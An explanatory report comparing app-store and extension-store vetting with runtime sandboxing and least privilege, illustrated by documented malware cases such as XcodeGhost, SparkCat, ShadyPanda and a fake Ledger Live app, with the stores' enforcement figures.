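# Vetting third-party tools at the marketplace versus constraining them at runtime

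## What does it mean to vet a tool or to constrain it?

Much of the software on a phone or computer consists of third-party tools, which come from neither the user nor the maker of the operating system. They include apps, browser extensions, code packages and add-ons for AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions). People find and install these tools through marketplaces, which here include app stores, extension stores, package registries and any other directory of tools. Some third-party tools are harmful, and platforms protect people from them in two main ways. In admission review, people or software check a tool before or as a marketplace lists it. In runtime enforcement, the operating system, browser or agent program limits what the tool can do while it runs.

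Platforms commonly combine vetting with runtime constraints. Apple, for instance, says the iPhone and iPad rely on centralised distribution and code signing, which support review, and on strict sandboxing, which constrains apps at runtime.

### From submission to recall

A hypothetical note-taking tool sorts and searches notes well, but it also copies the passwords saved on the user's computer to its developer's server. In *Appstore security*, a paper for the EU's network security agency ENISA, Dekker and Hogben (2011) modelled the path an app takes through a store, drawing on the Android, iPhone and Mozilla stores of the time. The note-taking tool would follow much the same path.

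The developer submits the tool, and the store runs an acceptance check. The store alone decides whether to accept the tool, and a rejection protects all the store's users at once. If the check misses the password code, the store packages the tool with a description and a manifest, which lists the permissions the tool needs, and publishes it.

The user then reads the description and ratings and decides to install the tool. The ratings are of limited help because, as Dekker and Hogben point out, most users rate an app for its functions and not its security, so this tool can earn high ratings just by taking notes well. The installer on her device may also apply checks set by the platform's maker, such as whether the tool has a valid signature.

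Next, the tool requests access to, for example, the documents folder and the network. On some platforms, a permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse this access; on others, the store approves it during review. Once the tool runs, the operating system permits or blocks its attempts to open files and reach servers, following rules set by the platform and the user. If those rules don't let the tool open the passwords, it can't steal them, even though the review failed to catch it.

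A developer may update a tool after the store has approved it. Any such change to the tool, or to content that it fetches, is a change after review, and it reopens the question of whether the tool should be approved. Ogata, Franklin and colleagues (2019), in *Vetting the Security of Mobile Applications*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, warn that analysts may have to treat an updated app as entirely new software. They also acknowledge that analysing every update before installation takes a lot of resources and makes users wait. Devices can install updates automatically, so a user who chose version 1 may be running version 7 without having chosen to update.

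Pinning defends against this by fixing an installation to one exact version, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Similarly, a digital signature on an approved app attests that the app is the same version the analysts examined, as Ogata and colleagues explain. However, a pinned installation also misses security fixes. Pinning covers only the pinned files, so if a tool downloads fresh content each time it starts, its behaviour can change while its hash stays the same.

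Recall means removing a tool from the marketplace or disabling it on devices after someone discovers harm, such as the password uploads. Removal from the marketplace alone protects only people who have not yet installed the tool, so platforms also act on the devices themselves. Google's *On-device protections* describes a daily scan of the apps on an Android device, whatever their source. The scanner automatically removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the user can turn back on.

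Recall can fail. Dekker and Hogben give the example of the DroidDream malware of 2011, which Android's removal mechanism could not clean up because the malicious code had escaped the sandbox, the enclosure in which Android runs each app. Recall on the device therefore depends partly on runtime enforcement having contained the app. Even a perfect recall cannot retrieve passwords that were already stolen, so the user has to change them.

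### How marketplaces check tools

Static scanning examines a tool's code without running it and tries to work out everything the code might do. In the note-taking tool, a scanner might find the routine that opens the password file. Some kinds of code are harder to analyse. Ogata and colleagues explain that analysts can fairly easily reverse engineer bytecode, the intermediate form in which Android apps usually come, but struggle to follow how data moves through machine code.

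In a test run, or dynamic analysis, the reviewer installs the tool on a real or simulated device and records what it does. This shows real behaviour, but only what the test happens to trigger, and Ogata and colleagues think a test run is unlikely to exercise all of a program's code. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive than either method. Writing in 2011, Dekker and Hogben thought some questions still needed human review, such as whether an app imitates another to fool people. They suggested reserving human attention for sensitive functions and for cases that automated tools had flagged.

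Identity checks vet the developer rather than the code. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) presents such a scheme as a way to stop malicious actors from hiding behind anonymity. It took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*), and apps from participating stores there must now come from verified developers. The worldwide rollout follows in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). People can still sideload an unverified app (install it from outside a store), but only after extra steps, including a 24-hour wait. The scheme does not fit neatly into either method because it is a check before installation, like the rest of admission review, but the device enforces it and the store need not be involved.

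Signing lets a device confirm who vouched for a tool and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the tool is safe, so the password-stealing note tool could carry a valid signature. On Macs, Apple keeps signing separate from notarization, a check that Apple performs on apps from outside its store, and says the two serve different goals. Apple still lets Mac users run unsigned and untrusted code.

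Some organisations vet apps themselves, even when a store has already reviewed them. Ogata and colleagues wrote for government agencies and companies that do this, and advise them not to assume that an app is safe for their purposes just because an official store carries it. Outsiders cannot see how thorough the store's review was. An employer can also apply stricter rules than a store with billions of customers could.

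All these checks can also wrongly flag harmless tools. The share of harmless tools that a check flags is its false-positive rate. A store that tunes its scanner to catch more malware will usually reject more honest developers too.

### How platforms limit running tools

A sandbox is an enclosure that lets a program reach only listed files, network addresses and functions. For the note-taking tool, the list might include one folder of notes and one server for syncing them. Declared permissions are a common way to draw up the list. The developer states in the manifest what the tool needs, and the platform refuses everything else. Permission prompts leave part of the decision to the user, but Dekker and Hogben caution that users often can't make it well, especially when prompts are frequent. Network limits restrict where a tool can send data, so a tool that has read the passwords but can't contact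 an outside server has no direct way to send them out.

Two design rules behind such limits come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, it refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for the second rule on the grounds that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate program stops working and somebody complains, whereas if the designer lists what is forbidden and forgets an item, the access goes through and nobody may notice.

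Saltzer and Schroeder made that argument about access, but it also applies to admission review. A store that lists every tool its scanner doesn't flag is working from a list of forbidden things. Developers whose tools are wrongly flagged get angry within days, but harmful tools that the scanner misses can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Authority and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the problem of the note-taking tool, under the name of the "borrowed program". A program that somebody else wrote can use everything that the person running it can use, so the borrower needs some faith in the supplier. Unless someone has audited the program completely, the borrower cannot be sure that it does not misuse the data, for instance by making an illicit copy. But for most organisations, they wrote, producing every program in-house, or even auditing each one thoroughly,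 would be "an unbearable economic burden". They proposed confinement instead, which means giving the program the data it needs and preventing it from passing that data on, though they thought that complete confinement on a shared machine might be impossible.

Confinement restricts a program's authority, meaning everything the program can do with the access it holds. The companion rule, least privilege, is that a program should get only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this rule because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and because it reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question of misuse arises. The second reason links confinement to vetting. If only three tools on a computer can open the password file, a reviewer looking for password theft has only those three to read.

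*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire to show how far ordinary systems were from this rule. The game needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save a file. On the widely used systems of the day, it ran with all the player's authority and could have searched her email and sold what it found. The operating system's rules allowed this, so there was no bug to fix; the system was working as specified.

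They also showed that the way a program receives its inputs affects how much authority it needs. One Unix command for copying a file takes the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. Another takes two files that the system has already opened for the user, and could do the job with access to nothing else. By the same reasoning, a note-taking tool that receives only the note the user has picked does not need access to the whole documents folder.

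A program's permission covers what it may do directly, while its authority also includes the effects it can bring about through other programs. In an online exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Karp gave the example of someone who has permission to call a service that updates a database in response. The caller therefore has authority to make that update. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "privilege". Authority is what matters to the person whose passwords are at stake, because a note-taking tool without network permission can still send data out if it can pass text to another program that has it.

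### Four ways a tool becomes harmful

The note-taking tool was malicious from the start. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) gives such cases their own branch, in which an attacker creates and advertises a new project to spread malicious code. The attacker can include the code from the first day or add it later, so even a tool with a dishonest author may be clean when the reviewer sees it.

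Other tools start out harmless, but their owners later choose to make them malicious. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) mentions protestware, packages whose maintainers change them to make a political point. The owner can also be someone new. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), a study of the main registry for JavaScript code, describes attackers who gain ownership of a popular abandoned package by showing enthusiasm for maintaining it. The registry then lists the attacker as the rightful owner, so checking the account or signature doesn't reveal a problem.

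An outsider can also hijack an honest owner's tool by stealing the owner's login or breaking into the machine that builds the software. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* ranks taking over maintainers' accounts as the second most common route, after typosquatting (publishing a package under a name easily mistaken for that of a popular one). Its example of a takeover is eslint, a tool that many JavaScript programmers use to check their code.

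Some harmful tools have no malicious author. Instead, a design flaw or programming error lets an attacker misuse what the tool can do. Ogata and colleagues attribute the prevalence of such flaws partly to developers who trade security for functions to save money and reach the market sooner. If the note-taking tool's developer meant no harm but left such a flaw in it, a maliciously written note might be enough to make the tool harm its user.

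A reviewer has to look for different things in each case, because hidden intent leaves different traces from a stolen login, and an honest mistake may leave none that look suspicious. Runtime enforcement depends less on the cause. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that a borrowed program without access to the borrower's own files can do only limited damage, whether it is malicious or merely malfunctions.

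### Two questions

We can therefore judge any scheme for protecting people from third-party tools by how often it lets a bad tool in and how much harm the tool can do once in. Admission review mainly affects how often bad tools get in, while runtime enforcement mainly affects how much harm they can do. Recall also affects the harm, since it determines how long a tool has to act.

Suppose attackers submit 1,000 harmful tools in a year and review stops 990 of them. If the ten that get in run with all their users' authority, the review's 99% success rate does not protect anyone who installs one. If each can open only its own folder of notes, the ten do much less harm, though they may still do some, because people keep private things in notes, sometimes including passwords. Stopping 995 instead of 990 would halve the number that get in, but it would halve the harm only if the remaining five had,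 on average, as many users and as much authority as the original ten. There is no particular reason to expect that of the tools that are hardest to catch.

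## How does app store review work, and what has got past it?

The 99% success rate in that example is invented. Nobody knows the real figure for any large store, because calculating it would require counting the harmful apps that the store approved and never found. But Apple and Google, which run the two main phone app stores, describe how they check apps and report how many they reject, and researchers and journalists have documented some harmful apps that got through.

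### How Apple reviews an app

A developer must first enrol with Apple. In 2025 Apple turned down more than 138,000 enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

The developer then submits the app with whatever a reviewer needs to try it, such as a demo account, and explains why the app needs any personal data. Some kinds of app, including banking and cryptocurrency apps, must come from the company that provides the service, not an individual developer. Apple's *App Review* sets out these requirements and says that the company reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours.

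Software screens each submission before a person looks at it. *App Store testers plow through up to 100 apps per day*, an older Cult of Mac article that draws on CNBC reporting, reports that reviewers had a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day and typically took 5 or 10 minutes to decide on each. A reviewer can try an app's main functions in that time but can hardly study its code.

Weekly submissions have kept growing, from nearly 150,000 in 2024 to about 175,000 in 2025. Apple now uses AI to look for malicious patterns, compare apps with one another and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers can focus on the doubtful cases. A member of the review team still vets every app before the store lists it, according to Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

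Apple also reviews updates, and it rejected nearly 800,000 of them in 2025. That year, Apple devices installed an average of 46.6 billion app updates a week automatically and only 0.7 billion at a user's request, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple's review is therefore the last chance to stop the great majority of updates before they are installed.

Apple also monitors apps after listing them. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 for what it calls bait-and-switch, in which a developer gets approval for something like a puzzle game or a calculator, then changes it to commit financial fraud. Reviewing updates does not prevent all such changes, because some developers hide functions in the approved version and switch them on later. Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions that year for hidden or undocumented features.

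### How Google Play checks an app

Google, by contrast, for years let developers publish on Android Market, the forerunner of Google Play, without any approval process, and it intended to continue doing so when it introduced a scanner called Bouncer. Lockheimer (2012) explained in *Android and Security* that Bouncer compared each uploaded app with known malware and ran it on a simulated Android device to look for hidden behaviour. It also examined new developer accounts and apps already in the store.

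Lockheimer reported that potentially malicious downloads from the store fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, when Bouncer was already running. Downloads are a better measure than blocked apps, since an app does no harm until someone installs it. However, Google could count only the downloads it recognised as potentially malicious, so the figure leaves out whatever Bouncer missed. According to Trend Micro, researchers showed within months that an app could tell when Bouncer was testing it, so an app that behaved well in the test could still misbehave on a phone.

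Google later added human reviewers. Kim (2015), in *Creating Better User Experiences on Google Play*, announced that a team of experts had for several months been reviewing apps before publication. According to Kim, developers had noticed no change and still got their apps into the store within hours.

Today the checks begin with the developer's account. Google asks new developers for a government photo ID and proof of address (*Verify your identity*). Anyone who opened a personal account after November 13, 2023 must also test the app privately with at least 12 testers for 14 days before publishing it, Android Authority reported. Many independent developers complained about this rule, and Google lowered the minimum from 20 testers. The rule probably does little to reveal malicious code, since a dishonest developer can pick friendly testers, but it makes replacing a banned account slower.

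Before reviewing an app, Google Play runs checks for problems such as missing declarations and frequent crashes. The checks take at most 15 minutes, and Google's *Detect app issues early with pre-review checks* warns that an app can pass them all and still fail the review.

In Google's review process, as the company described it in 2020, an automated analyser examines an app's code, runs the app, and refers it to a security analyst if it finds something suspicious. A harmful app that the analyser doesn't flag might therefore reach Google Play without a security analyst ever opening it. At Apple, by contrast, a person looks at every app. Google has since added generative AI to the process to help its human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster.

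Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and repeats checks after publication. Play Protect, its scanner on Android devices, now performs over 350 billion app scans a day.

### What the enforcement figures measure

Both companies publish yearly totals. The 2024 figures below come from Apple, MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) and TechSpot, and the 2025 figures come from the two companies.

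| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apple: apps removed from the store | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apple: apps removed for fraud | 38,315 | 90,608 |
| Apple: apps removed for bait-and-switch | over 17,000 | nearly 59,000 |
| Google: apps blocked before publication | 2.36 million | over 1.75 million |
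| Google: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | over 80,000 |

Most of the two million submissions that Apple rejected in 2025 were not attacks. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and unfinished apps, in 1.35 million rejections. It cited its safety rules in only 151,159, or about 7%, and those rules also cover pornography and badly moderated user posts. Some malicious apps were probably rejected under other headings, such as privacy violations, which accounted for 443,000 rejections, but Apple gives no separate count of malware. Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so an app rejected three times adds three to the total. It approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

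Google's 1.75 million is a similar mixture. It counts apps that broke any of the store's policies.

Even a count of rejected malware alone is not enough to calculate the miss rate, which is the share of harmful apps that review lets through. If a store rejects 50,000 malicious apps in a year and approves another 500, it has missed about 1% of the malicious apps submitted, but if it approves another 50,000, it has missed half.

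For the same reason, changes from year to year are hard to interpret. Google blocked about a quarter fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024. It presents its 2025 figures as evidence that its protections deter bad actors, which may well be right, but a scanner that had become worse at spotting bad apps would also block fewer. Apple's bait-and-switch removals more than tripled over the same period, either because more developers tried it or because Apple got better at noticing.

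Removals are slightly better evidence of what review missed, because every removed app had passed review. But many were harmless, or were harmless when Apple approved them. Apple removed 72,271 apps in 2025 under its design rules, which it attributes to a continuing clean-up of outdated apps.

The figures are also a poor guide to the false-positive rate. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appealed removals involved illegality or fraud, but it also decides the appeals. Researchers have tried to judge review more directly by measuring how many phones carry malware from inside and outside Google Play.

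### What reviewers could not see

The best-documented failures show why some harmful apps are hard for even a careful reviewer to catch. In the simplest case, the harmful behaviour does not yet exist during review. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) showed that an app could pass Apple's review and then turn malicious on instructions from its makers.

Apple approved the Jekyll app seven days after the researchers submitted it, according to Computerworld. The researchers installed it on their own iPhones, confirmed that it worked and withdrew it before anyone else had downloaded it, so there was no harm to other users to undo. They disclosed the attack to Apple months before they published, according to Virus Bulletin's *Greetz from academe* (2014), and this seems to be how Apple learned of it. One app can't show how often such attacks succeed.

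In 2015, the XcodeGhost malware got past review in a different way, through apps that honest developers had unknowingly infected. Somebody had altered a copy of Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps, and posted links to it on forums popular with developers. Many developers in China used this copy because it downloaded much faster there than Apple's own. It added malicious code to the apps as they were built, so the developers would not have found it by reading the code they had written. Checking developers' identities didn't help either, because the apps really did come from well-known companies, including the maker of the messaging app WeChat.

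Outsiders knew of just over 50 apps infected with XcodeGhost in 2015, according to MacRumors' *'XcodeGhost' Malware Attack in 2015 Impacted 128 Million iOS Users* (2021), though some researchers estimated that there were around 4,000. Apple had a much better count in internal emails, which CISO MAG dates to September 21, 2015. The public saw them only in 2021, when they became evidence in a lawsuit between Apple and Epic Games. According to the emails, 128 million customers, 18 million of them in the United States, had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps a total of 203 million times.

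Apple took down affected apps and worked with their developers to get them back into the store, but 128 million people had already installed one. An Apple manager warned in the emails that sending a message to all of them would take at least a week, on top of several days for translation. When Vice asked about this for its 2021 article *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, Apple answered that it had kept users informed, but did not specifically say that it had notified every victim.

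The code did little. It could collect details such as the app's name and the device type, and Apple said it had no information suggesting that anyone had used the code maliciously. The case is therefore better evidence of how far one compromised tool can spread through a reviewed store than of how much damage results.

SparkCat did more harm with far fewer downloads. This malware searches a phone's photos for pictures of recovery phrases, the lists of words that give access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and sends them to the attackers. Here the reviewer could see the request for photo access but not its purpose. One infected app, a food delivery service called ComeCome, asked for access when the user opened its customer support chat, where people often do want to send a picture.

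Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* reported ten infected apps on Google Play, with more than 242,000 downloads, and eleven on the App Store, for which it had no download figure. Kaspersky published the report in February 2025 and estimated that the attacks had begun by March 2024, so the malware went unreported for about eleven months. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings. It could not tell whether the developers of the infected apps had added the code themselves or unknowingly used an infected component, as in the XcodeGhost case.

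Both stores removed the apps. Apple added that the eleven shared code with 89 others that it had already rejected or removed, as Engadget's *Kaspersky researchers find screenshot-reading malware on the App Store and Google Play* reported. Apple had evidently come across related apps before, which counts in favour of its review, but it still let these eleven through. Apple did not say how many of the 89 it had rejected at the start and how many it had removed only after users could install them, so the share that review caught is unknown.

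Victims could not change a stolen recovery phrase as they could a password, so they had to create a new wallet and move their money there before the thieves took it.

Removal did not keep this kind of malware out for long. Later in 2025 Kaspersky found a second photo-stealing program, SparkKitty, in both stores. Kaspersky's *Your cat pics are at risk* reports that people had installed the infected Google Play app more than 10,000 times. In April 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported a new variant of SparkCat in two App Store apps and one Google Play app, and judged that the same developers had made it. They had put more effort into hiding what the code did, using methods that are rare in mobile malware. The stores had studied the original for a year by then, so comparing apps with known malware evidently has limits when the attacker keeps rewriting the code.

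### What review can catch and a sandbox cannot

In April 2026, a fake version of Ledger Live, an app for managing cryptocurrency, appeared in Apple's Mac App Store. Users entered their recovery phrases when the app asked for them, and thieves took $9.5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Fake Crypto Wallet App That Stole $9.5 Million* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls fake Ledger app and Freecash in rough day* reported that at least 50 people lost money between April 7 and April 13, including three who lost more than a million dollars each.

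The app was in the store for about two weeks before Apple removed it. Removing the app did not bring back the money, which the thieves had passed through a service that disguises where cryptocurrency comes from. Apple told DL News that it works hard to fight malicious apps.

A sandbox would not have protected these victims. The app did not need to open any other program's files, because users gave it the secret themselves, and many honest apps send what users type to the developer's server. Most users would not have learned much from a permission prompt either, since the app needed no unusual access.

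The fake Ledger Live app is harder to excuse than SparkCat because a reviewer had several chances to catch it. The app used another company's name, Apple's rules require cryptocurrency apps to come from the company that provides the service, and the real Ledger Live does not ask for recovery phrases in this way. When MacRumors reported the theft, it was not publicly known how the app had passed review. If the developer changed it after approval, the reviewer may have had less evidence, but could still have checked the app's name and the developer's identity from the start.

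Review stops many impostors. Apple rejected over 371,000 submissions in 2025 because they copied other apps, were spam or otherwise misled users. A reviewer has to know about the original to recognise a copy, and a store can compare each new app with the two million it already carries. A phone's operating system doesn't have that catalogue to compare against, and a convincing copy of a banking app may use exactly the same functions as the real one.

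Subscription fraud is similar. A torch app might offer a free trial on a large button, with a notice in tiny grey letters that it will then charge $10 a week. The user taps the button, and the store's ordinary payment system takes the money. The phone permits every step, and the wording and layout of the screen make it fraudulent. Google lists hidden subscriptions alongside malware among the harms it tries to keep out of its store. A reviewer who tries the app for five minutes can spot this fraud, provided the developer shows them the same screen as everyone else.

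Reviewers can also judge whether an app needs the access it requests, such as whether a torch app has a good reason to read the user's contacts. A sandbox only enforces the permissions an app has been given. Google says it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. Limiting permissions during review makes runtime enforcement more effective, because an app with fewer permissions can do less damage if it later turns out to be malicious.

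## How well have browser extension stores kept out malicious extensions?

It is harder to limit the permissions of browser extensions, small programs that people add to a browser to block adverts, check grammar or find discounts. Many of them need to read whatever page the user is on. An ad blocker has to work on every site, so it also runs on the pages of the user's bank, email service and doctor.

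On a phone, the bank and the email service usually have separate apps, and the sandbox stops other apps from reading their data. In a browser, both are pages in the same program, and an extension with access to every site can read and change them. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the browser has already decrypted the page, and a strong password doesn't help once the user has logged in. Some extensions can also copy cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, which may let a thief into an account without the password. The user granted the extension all of this access when she installed it.

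Extensions also update automatically. Chrome asks the user again if a new version needs significantly more access, but an extension that can already read every page rarely needs more. Digital Watch's *Over 2.3 million users hit by Chrome and Edge extension malware* describes a 2025 case in which updates turned useful extensions into spyware without users clicking anything. One was a popular colour picker, whose colour-picking feature kept working.

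### How the stores review extensions

Google reviews every new extension before offering it in the Chrome Web Store. According to *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024), extensions that ask for powerful access, such as access to all sites, get a more thorough review. Google also removes extensions it later finds harmful.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used to have human reviewers check extensions before its store listed them. In 2017 it began publishing most extensions after automated checks alone, with human reviewers looking at them later, starting with the riskiest. The change spared developers a long wait, but users can now install a harmful extension before any person has looked at it. Mozilla still reviews a small set of recommended extensions by hand before release.

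It is hard to say whether more malware gets into Mozilla's store as a result. Neither approach kept out GhostPoster, a spying and ad fraud campaign. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* reports that 17 GhostPoster extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft Edge were downloaded over 840,000 times in total. The stores removed them, but users who had already installed one had to uninstall it themselves.

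### Two measurements of the Chrome Web Store

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, a system Google built to find malicious extensions in its store. It combined automated analysis of an extension's code and behaviour with human experts' judgement. Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of those submitted. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, and the researchers put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5%.

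Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1% of the total, escaped immediate detection, but they infected over 50 million Chrome users, an average of more than 500,000 per extension. The high detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people were exposed. It also comes from Google's assessment of its own system and, like the Bouncer figure, leaves out malware that nobody recognised.

Hsu, Tran and Fass examined extensions that Google had removed from the Chrome Web Store by May 2023, using ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. Google had removed 10,426 for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking its policies. The researchers also examined 184 extensions with known security flaws, some of which were still in the store.

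Together these extensions had 346 million users, of whom 280 million had installed malware. Someone with three harmful extensions counts three times in these figures. But the figures leave out people who had uninstalled an extension before its removal, because the store counts only browsers that were active in the past week.

The extensions with malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because an earlier version may already have been malicious. The figure could also be too high for some extensions, since one that downloaded its malicious code from a server might have been harmless for part of that time. The worst case, an extension called TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013, and Google found malware in it in June 2022.

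One study found that Google removed half of all malicious extensions within 25 minutes, while another found that they lasted 380 days on average. The studies cover different years, and Google may have become slower. The 380-day average also comes from a service that copies the store once a day, which misses most of the extensions that Google removes within minutes, so it mainly describes malware that had already got past the first checks. A few very old extensions like TeleApp raise the average further. Most likely, Google quickly catches what it recognises, while the rest can stay for a long time. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), another study of the store, also found that removal took months or even years after an offending version was published.

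Google missed some fairly easy chances to act sooner. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed between those dates. The researchers concluded that Google was not comparing extensions' code, which Apple says it does with apps. Google had also removed 1,041 extensions by a single developer for malware, while 434 others by the same developer were still in the store.

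Shared code is only a reason to look more closely, however. Over 5,500 extensions with no known problems also shared code with harmful ones or were in the same group of similar extensions, sometimes because developers had copied the same public example. One extension had the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions the malicious part needed to work. A small change to its manifest would have made it dangerous, so reviewers need to check new permissions as carefully as new code.

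Users didn't give harmful extensions noticeably lower ratings, and antivirus companies seem to have paid little attention to them. *Did I Vet You Before?* searched VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware, and found that 95% were not in the database. The scanners had probably never seen these extensions, so the result doesn't show that they would have missed them.

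Better scanners may help, but malicious extensions are hard to detect. *It’s not Easy* (2025) trained three machine-learning classifiers on 7,140 malicious extensions and 63,598 harmless ones. The classifiers did well in the laboratory, but malicious extensions had changed since those in the training data. When run on newer extensions, the classifiers helped the researchers find 68 malicious ones that had passed Google's review, but also flagged more than a thousand as likely malicious. Checking that many is a lot of work for human reviewers if most of the warnings are false.

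### Hijacked, patient and sold

SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) describes an attack on Cyberhaven, which sells a Chrome extension that stops employees from doing things like copying files from an important database to an insecure tool. On December 24, 2024, an attacker phished a Cyberhaven employee to gain access to the Chrome Web Store, then published a malicious version of the extension. According to Cyberhaven, its security team noticed late the next day and removed that version within an hour.

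As with XcodeGhost, checking the developer's identity would not have helped. Google could have noticed that the new version did something the old one didn't, but the update still reached users. The same attackers had put their code into at least 35 other extensions, and the campaign affected about 2.6 million users, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025). Cyberhaven had security staff who were willing to work on Christmas Day, but someone who maintains a free extension as a hobby may not notice a compromise for weeks.

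In the ShadyPanda campaign, the attackers owned the extensions from the start and waited before making them malicious. One of them, a cleaning tool called Clean Master, worked normally for about five years, gained over 200,000 installations and earned "Featured" and "Verified" labels in the store. In mid-2024 the attackers sent a malicious update to Clean Master and four other extensions, which together had more than 300,000 installations. From then on, each infected browser checked every hour for new instructions and ran whatever code it received. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) draws this account from Koi Security, which reported the campaign in December 2025.

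About 4 million of the 4.3 million users in that headline had installed five other Edge extensions, which the same publisher added to the store only in 2023 and used for a separate spying operation, so the figure overstates what the publisher gained by being patient. Still, Clean Master may have been harmless in 2019, in which case even a very careful reviewer might have found nothing wrong with it.

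Koi, which sells security products, blamed stores for "no ongoing monitoring" after approval. That seems too strong, since Google removed over 10,000 listed extensions for malware during the period Hsu and colleagues studied, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* notes that many of ShadyPanda's earlier extensions lasted only weeks. But the stores failed to catch the Clean Master update for more than a year. Koi warned that browsers remained infected after the stores removed the extensions.

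Attackers can buy an extension that is already popular instead of spending years building up their own. In August 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported 19 extensions that stole cryptocurrency and login details. The extensions had about 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). The attackers had made some of them and bought others from their original developers, according to *19 Chrome and Edge extensions found with wallet stealing* by the security vendor GajShield.

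The buyer of an extension gets its users, its good ratings and all its permissions. The sale may be legal, and the original developer may not know what the buyer intends.

### The largest cases of 2026

The largest finding of 2026 by number of users seems to be one from February. A researcher called Q Continuum examined the network traffic of Chrome extensions and found 287, with 37.4 million users, that were sending out people's browsing history or search results. The researcher linked them to 32 entities. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* notes that not all of them were malicious, since some needed to send the data to perform their intended functions.

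The largest case of more clearly deceptive extensions came in October. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions with an estimated 13.4 million installations. They offered features such as converting PDFs or finding manuals, but also sent users' searches through their operators' servers on the way to Yahoo or Bing. This earned the operators referral payments and let them see what people searched for, which can include illnesses and debts. The servers could also have sent people to phishing pages, but Tuckner found no evidence that they did (Arntz, 2026, *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*).

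The 13.4 million installations built up over a decade, so the number of people who had one of these extensions at any one time may have been much lower. Most of the extensions were unlisted, so people could install them through a direct link but could not find them by searching the store. The operators brought in users with adverts, including on Google's advertising network. An unlisted extension still benefits from the official store's reputation, but fewer outsiders are likely to come across it and report it.

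*StegoAd* (Paganini, June 2026) reported that Microsoft had shut down a campaign of 119 extensions in its Edge store. The campaign had lasted at least two years and had about 2.6 million installations. Microsoft's security team had been tracking the people behind it.

Outside researchers found most of the other cases described here. That may make the stores look worse than they are, because security companies publicise what they find, while stores remove thousands of extensions without announcing each one. Still, the stores' checks missed extensions that outsiders found with less information about developers and users. *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026), for example, reports that Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installations, in July 2026, only after outside experts found that it was sending a third party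 the addresses of sites people visited.

### What Manifest V3 changes

Google introduced Manifest V3, Chrome's current set of rules for extensions, in November 2020. The previous rules let extensions download code from a developer's server after approval, so a reviewer could approve an extension without seeing much of what it would do. Under Manifest V3, all the code must be in the package the developer submits. An attacker who wants to add new code must therefore send an update through the store, which gives Google another chance to catch it.

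Extensions took years to move to the new rules. Hsu and colleagues found that almost 62% still used the old ones in July 2023, although Chrome has since stopped supporting them. Enforcement of the ban is also only partly automatic, so Google still has to find extensions that break it.

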